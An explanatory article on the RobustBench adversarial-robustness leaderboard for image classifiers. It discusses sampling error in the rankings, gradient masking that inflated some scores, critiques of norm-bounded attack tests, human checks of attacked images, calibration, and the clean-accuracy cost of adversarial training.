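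All ten models above DeepMind's in the CIFAR-10 L-infinity table use generated images, either directly or through an older model they build on. Two of the ten are WRN-28-10s, which have less than a seventh as many parameters as the DeepMind models they beat.

The ranking has changed little since 2024. Carlini used an earlier copy of the leaderboard as a test question for a language model in *Initial Query*. In that copy, Peng's model is first and DeepMind's are seventh to ninth. Four entries from only two papers have since moved DeepMind down. The April 2026 copy includes no papers from after 2024 and omits Wu's transformers. In September 2025, Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, listed the RobustBench code as last changed that March. The table may therefore no longer show the best published results.

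Small gaps between entries mean little in any case, because the test set has only 10,000 images. Another 10,000 pictures of the same kind would give a somewhat different score. For a model with 66.10% robust accuracy, the standard error, which measures the typical size of this variation, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.661\times 0.339}{10{,}000}}\approx 0.0047,$$

or 0.47 percentage points.

This figure doesn't directly apply to the gap between two entries, because all models are tested on the same images. The gap's standard error depends on the number of images, $m$, that exactly one of the two models gets wrong. If the models are equally good overall, the standard error is about $\sqrt{m}/10{,}000$. Rebuffi and colleagues' three snapshots of one model give an idea of $m$. On average, each snapshot made 888 errors that the other two avoided, so any two differed on an average of at least 1,776 images.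 That makes the standard error of the gap at least 0.42 points, and models from separate training runs probably differ at least as much.

Peng leads Wang by 38 images, or 0.38 points, which is too small a margin to show that the new architecture is better. The three DeepMind models in places 11 to 13 are within 69 images of each other, and the model in 14th place is eight images behind the last of them. The order of these four models could easily change with a different test set.

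The larger gains are unlikely to be due to sampling error. Wang's model withstood the attacks on 413 more images than the best DeepMind model. Even if the two models had never failed on the same image, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.8 points, a fifth of the gap. By the same calculation, Bartoldson's lead of 2.64 points over Peng is also unlikely to be due to sampling error.

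The same training recipe also gives a slightly different model each time. Wang and colleagues trained one WRN-28-10 configuration five times and got 63.35%, plus or minus 0.12 points. This variation is smaller than the uncertainty from the test images, but it is another reason to ignore gaps of a few tenths of a point.

### High scores that further attacks lowered

An entry can also have a high AutoAttack score because the attacks work badly on it. Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024), in *MeanSparse*, took the leading models and added a small operation before each activation function, without any further training. If $a$ is a value inside the network, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of such values over the training images, the operation is

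$$a\mapsto\begin{cases}\mu & \text{if } |a-\mu|\le \alpha\sigma,\\ a & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The reasoning is that small variations around the mean carry little information about the picture, but an attacker can exploit them. Blocking them should therefore reduce clean accuracy only slightly. The operation raised the AutoAttack scores of Bartoldson's model and of Wang's leading models for L2 and CIFAR-100.

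However, the operation is flat around the mean, so its gradient there is zero, which weakens gradient-based attacks. Amini and colleagues acknowledge this and addressed it with two tests on a much smaller network, a ResNet-18. MeanSparse still helped against Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, and an attack they designed themselves removed only a small part of the improvement.

A different attack on the large models removed all of it. The attacker runs the real network to see what it answers, but replaces the flat operation with a smoother stand-in when computing gradients. APGD then has a direction to follow again. The scores fell as follows:

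| Table | Original model | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, best known |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 | 84.97% | 87.28% | 84.33% |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

In all three tables, the modified model scored slightly below the one it was meant to improve. The differences are small enough to be due to chance, but the claimed gains of about two points did not appear.

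In the earlier case, a paper from late 2021 extended one of DeepMind's own models, the 66.56% one, with a neural-ODE block, a component that computes its output by solving a differential equation. The resulting model scored 71.28% under AutoAttack. If RobustBench ranked models by AutoAttack alone, DeepMind would have lost first place more than a year before Wang's paper.

A simple attack showed that this entry's robustness was overstated. It tested the modified model on adversarial examples made against the original DeepMind model, whose gradients work normally. Together with AutoAttack, these examples lowered the modified model's robust accuracy to 64.20%, 2.36 points below the original's.

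RobustBench automatically flags the neural-ODE entry as potentially unreliable but not the MeanSparse entries, so someone still needs to design an attack for entries like MeanSparse. In *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, Kai Wang (2026) proposes another addition to leading models and warns that a standard evaluation would overstate its robustness, so he also tests it with attacks made against substitute models, including the original classifier.

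Ordinary adversarially trained networks have held up much better. A newer attack called MALT lowered the score of Wang's top-ranked CIFAR-100 model by 0.01 points.

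## Does a higher score mean a more robust model?

Nearly every model near the top of the RobustBench tables was trained against the kind of attack that the test uses. This training is an efficient way to raise the score, but the score doesn't show whether the models also withstand anything else. Critics questioned this before RobustBench existed, and several groups have since tested it.

### What real attackers do

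Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, looked for real situations in which an attacker would have to make a change too small to notice, and found no convincing example. Someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match has to get past software that recognises the broadcast, but can crop the picture because viewers don't mind. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over or put a bag on it, which takes no knowledge of machine learning. Norms are also a poor measure of what people notice. Shifting a picture by one pixel is hard to see, yet for most images it is a large change in any of the usual norms.

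The simplest attack they describe is to submit unaltered pictures and wait for a mistake. Adversarial training often makes this easier, because it tends to lower accuracy on unaltered images. DeepMind's October 2020 model mislabels 8.9% of the unaltered CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 5.2% for the unprotected classifier in the same table.

Gilmer and his co-authors also tried other changes on a handwritten-digit classifier from Mądry's group, which nobody had broken within its L-infinity limit. When they altered only the background pixels, with no limit on the size of the changes, the classifier failed on every image. Drawing a line across the digit at a random angle caused an error after a median of six attempts.

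The maintainers of RobustBench accept part of this. Croce and colleagues call robustness to small norm-bounded changes necessary but not sufficient, and warn that a good score doesn't guarantee safety in real use. They are right that it is necessary, because an attacker who may do anything may also make small changes, so a classifier that fails against those isn't secure against a freer attacker either. But the digit classifier shows that a high score against small changes can be weak evidence of robustness to other attacks.

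Goodfellow, whose 2014 paper helped establish the norm-bounded test, also co-wrote the critique. According to the critique, he and his colleagues meant the test as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate, and hoped that a solution would carry over to other problems. Instead, the best methods optimised the test's own measure, and the resulting robustness didn't seem to carry over. Goodfellow adds in a footnote that work on small changes can still be useful basic research.

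Some of the field's toughest critics now defend the test on similar grounds. One is Nicholas Carlini, who had helped show that 18 published defences were weaker than reported. In *Position*, Rando, Zhang, Carlini and colleagues (2025) compare the test with newer research on attacks against language models. They consider even the norm-bounded problem largely unsolved after a decade. But researchers can at least agree on what counts as a successful attack and compare methods, which is much harder when the attacker's goal is to make a language model write something "harmful". They recommend well-defined problems like the norm-bounded one for scientific work, and they want papers to state whether they aim at scientific understanding or at real security. Gilmer's group had criticised papers that claim to aim at real security, so the two positions are closer than they first appear.

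### Whether the changes are really small

RobustBench limits how much an attack can change an image. The limits come from earlier research and should leave the true label of every test image unchanged. Bartoldson and colleagues checked this on the 2,629 images that their record model got wrong under AutoAttack. The model mislabels about 630 test images even without an attack, so some of the 2,629 were difficult to begin with.

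Three members of the research team labelled the attacked images, rating their confidence in each answer as high or low, and then labelled the original versions. GPT-4 also labelled the attacked images. The three people's average accuracy was about 64% on the attacked images, 25% lower than on the originals. Assuming they would have labelled the other 7,371 images correctly, they would average 90.46% over the whole test set. On the same assumption, GPT-4 would score 85.31%.

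The team counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four people gave the right label, or if one of them did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. Some had become too ambiguous to recognise. In 39% of the invalid images, most of the people made the same mistake as the network, because the attack had produced a fairly clear picture of the wrong class.

Invalid images affect how to read the ranking because a classifier is marked correct for labeling an image "horse" even when people no longer see a horse in it, and the top entries differ by far fewer images than the 727 invalid ones. However, invalid images don't explain why classifiers trail people. Removing them raises the model's score from 73.71% to 79.49% and the human estimate from 90.46% to 96.46%, so the gap stays at about 17 points.

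The human estimate is rough. It comes from three researchers who knew the purpose of the study, which is a small and unusual sample. The attacks also targeted the network, so the result doesn't show how people would do against attacks designed to fool them. The team looked for invalid images only among its own model's failures, so the 79.49% figure favors that model and isn't comparable with other models' scores. The team has put some of the images in a public online quiz so that others can add to the estimate.

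Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2021), in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*, argued that the changes are unrealistically strong because simple software can detect them. Their detector uses a Fourier transform, which breaks an image down into coarse and fine patterns, and a small classifier then judges from the strength of each pattern whether someone has tampered with the image. They counted an attack as successful only if it fooled the network and escaped the detector:

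$$\text{success under defence}=\text{success rate}\times\text{share of attacks that the detector misses}.$$

On CIFAR-10, AutoAttack fooled their network every time, but the best version of the detector that uses only the image caught all of its attacks. The same detector missed 53.33% of the images from DeepFool and 42.67% of those from Carlini and Wagner's attack, both of which are older than AutoAttack.

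These results reflect the size of the changes more than anything specific to AutoAttack. The detector also caught every image from PGD and from two simpler gradient attacks. DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack search for the smallest change that works, and a very small one was enough here because the network had no adversarial training. The detector also raised about eight false alarms for every hundred attacks it caught. Most importantly, none of the attacks was designed to evade the detector, and Carlini and Wagner had already defeated many earlier detectors with attacks that were.

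Lorenz's group also found that gradient attacks became easier to detect on larger images, and concluded that results on CIFAR-10 may not carry over to practical uses. The conclusion is reasonable, but their experiment is weak support for it because it tested detection and included no adversarially trained models. DeepMind's ImageNet results are better evidence, since generated images helped much less there than on CIFAR-10.

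*Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a study of what makes image classifiers well-behaved, repeats these objections and adds that AutoAttack is of little use for comparing ordinary classifiers. The attack reduces nearly all models without adversarial training to less than 10% accuracy, so the study relies mainly on weaker attacks.

### Attacks and images that the models had not met

Gowal's group has itself studied how far robustness carries over from one kind of attack to another. Croce, Rebuffi and colleagues (2023), in *Seasoning Model Soups for Robustness to Adversarial and Natural Distribution Shifts*, with Gowal as the last author, note that a classifier trained under one norm remains vulnerable to attacks under another. They took one robust WRN-28-10, briefly retrained copies of it for other norms, and averaged the parameters:

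$$\theta^{w}=\sum_i w_i\,\theta^i,\qquad \sum_i w_i=1.$$

The weights $w_i$ set how much each kind of robustness counts, and anyone can change them without further training. The group tested these "soups" on CIFAR-10 under L-infinity, L2 and L1, which limits the sum of the sizes of the individual changes. The best soup classified 42.0% of images correctly under all three attacks, compared with 47.2% for a network trained on all three at once. Both figures may be too high, because the group used 40 steps of APGD instead of the full AutoAttack. Still, some soups withstood L2 attacks better than the network trained specifically for L2, which shows that the different kinds of robustness partly overlap.

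Robustness carries over less well to changes of a different type. Dai et al. (2023), in *MultiRobustBench*, tested 16 defended models on nine types of attack, including geometric distortions and colour changes, each at 20 strengths. Average robustness across the attacks had improved over time, but every model did worse than random guessing against its worst-case attack. This test is very demanding, since a model fails if it is weak against any one of the 180 attacks, but it is the one that matters if the attacker can choose the method.

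The largest study of this kind is more favourable to the ranking. *OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested 706 robust models on 23 changes in the source or quality of the images and six kinds of unfamiliar attack. Robustness was lower than on the standard test, by an average of 18% for CIFAR-10 models trained under L-infinity, 31% for those trained under L2 and 24% on ImageNet. But models that did better on the standard test also did better under the new conditions, and the relationship was close enough to a straight line for the team to predict one result from the other.

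Li et al. used the same line to predict that existing methods are unlikely to become highly robust under changed conditions, even if their standard scores keep rising, and then checked that prediction. They found that extra data, data augmentation and better architectures can improve robustness under those conditions. DeepMind had used the first two to raise its standard scores, so at least some techniques work in both settings.

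RobustBench's maintainers had found a similar pattern in their collection of models. They tested the models on three variants of CIFAR-10: one with common corruptions such as noise and blur, one with newly sampled test images, and one with images from another source. Models with higher robust accuracy also labelled more of these images correctly. That alone is weak evidence, because these models often have higher clean accuracy too, and a better classifier should do better on all three sets. But the maintainers also ran AutoAttack on the variants, and robust accuracy there rose with robust accuracy on the original test set.

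A model's rank is therefore a fairly good guide to how it compares with other models under moderately different conditions, but its percentage score doesn't apply under those conditions. Neither result is much evidence that a model would withstand an attacker who can choose the type of change.

RobustBench has a separate ranking for common corruptions, where the changes are accidental and the score is an average over many kinds of corruption. The DeepMind group also worked on this problem in *Defending against image corruptions through adversarial augmentations* (Calian and colleagues, 2021), with Gowal as last author.

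### Confidence in the wrong places

Robust accuracy depends only on which class gets the highest score. Many applications also need reliable confidence estimates, which adversarial training can make less reliable. A classifier is well calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are correct. Croce and colleagues measured the average mismatch between confidence and accuracy at 21% for models trained under L-infinity, compared with 4% for an ordinary model. One robust model had a mismatch of 70%. Most of the robust models were underconfident. Dividing all the scores by a suitable constant corrects much of the mismatch. L2 models can be better calibrated than ordinary ones even without this correction.

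The L-infinity models were also worse than ordinary classifiers at detecting pictures that belonged to none of their classes. The maintainers tested them on CIFAR-100 images, house numbers and textures, and checked whether low confidence could be used to identify these pictures. L2 models did about as well as ordinary ones.

Models with higher scores tended to be more evenly robust across the ten classes, although deer remained unusually easy to attack under L-infinity. Some training methods were exceptions. MART, for instance, produced larger differences between classes than other methods with similar robust accuracy.

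Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, examined what else a network confidently accepts as, say, a cat. They started from random noise and adjusted it until the network reported more than 90% confidence in the class. After collecting many such images, they estimated in how many independent directions the images vary, using the participation ratio

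$$d=\frac{\big(\sum_j\lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j\lambda_j^2},$$

where each $\lambda_j$ is the variance in one direction. If the images varied equally in ten directions and not at all in the others, $d$ would be 10.

For real photographs of one CIFAR-10 class, $d$ is about 10, but for an ordinary network it is about 3,060, almost the full 3,072 dimensions of the image space. The paper calls this mismatch exponential because the number of possible images typically grows exponentially with the dimension. If the images that a network classifies as cats extend in nearly every direction, a picture of a dog will never be far from one of them, which may be why adversarial examples exist. In a simplified model where the images in a class form an ellipsoid, the squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid fell from about 500 to about 50 as the ellipsoid grew to fill all the dimensions.

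Salvatore and colleagues measured 18 networks from RobustBench, including one of the DeepMind models from 2021 and the later leaders by Wang, Peng and Bartoldson. The more robust networks had lower values of $d$, although nobody had trained them to lower it. The most robust networks still had a $d$ of about 250, roughly 25 times the figure for photographs. Most of the images the networks accepted looked like noise, but the best networks accepted recognisable horses, dogs and deer for a few classes.

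This is some of the best evidence that a higher score reflects a real change in how a network processes images, and that the change is far from complete. It doesn't establish that lower dimension causes robustness, since adversarial training could produce both. The 90% threshold also complicates the comparison, because robust networks typically give only 60% to 70% confidence to test images they label correctly, while ordinary networks often give more than 95%. Robust networks therefore give the samples much higher confidence than they give most real photographs.

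### The cost in ordinary accuracy

RobustBench lists clean accuracy next to robust accuracy, but it doesn't show how accurate a comparable model would be without adversarial training. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) added that comparison for 186 robust models. The table gives the average loss of clean accuracy in percentage points. The middle column includes only models for which Bunzel found a published result with exactly the same architecture.

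| Ranking | All robust models, against the best ordinary model | Against the same architecture | Ten most robust models, against the best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity | 12.01 | 7.92 (41 models) | 5.85 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 | 7.71 | 4.04 (9 models) | 5.70 |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity | 29.47 | 13.96 (10 models) | 21.21 |
| ImageNet, L-infinity | 17.88 | 8.52 (30 models) | 13.06 |

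Comparisons with the best ordinary model overstate how much adversarial training reduces accuracy, because they also reflect differences in architecture and training data. Matching the architecture helps, but Bunzel took the ordinary results from published papers and model collections, each with its own training recipe. For 94 models there was no exact match, so Bunzel used a related network instead. The substitute for the WRN-70-16 was a WRN-40-8, which has a clean accuracy of 95.34%. DeepMind's best CIFAR-10 model under L-infinity, at 92.23%, is about three points below that, and Wang's, at 93.25%, is about two points below. The leading models have become more accurate as well as more robust.

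Whether the loss is worth accepting depends on how often attacks occur. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce an example from earlier work by Goodfellow and others, in which a protected model was the better choice only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time. The same reasoning works for the ranking. Suppose that an unprotected classifier has clean accuracy $c_0$ and fails on every attacked image, while a protected one has clean accuracy $c$ and robust accuracy $r$. The protected one makes fewer mistakes overall once the share of attacked images exceeds

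$$p=\frac{c_0-c}{(c_0-c)+r}.$$

If the alternative is the unprotected classifier in the CIFAR-10 table, the threshold $p$ is 5.3% for DeepMind's October 2020 model, 3.7% for its March 2021 model and 1.5% for Bartoldson's. If the alternative is instead the best ordinary classifier in Bunzel's comparison, which has 99.5% clean accuracy, and it also fails whenever someone attacks it, $p$ for Bartoldson's model rises to 7.3%.

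These thresholds apply if all mistakes are equally harmful and attackers stay within the 8/255 limit. If some attackers use larger or different changes that fool both classifiers, attacks have to be more frequent before the protected classifier is the better choice.
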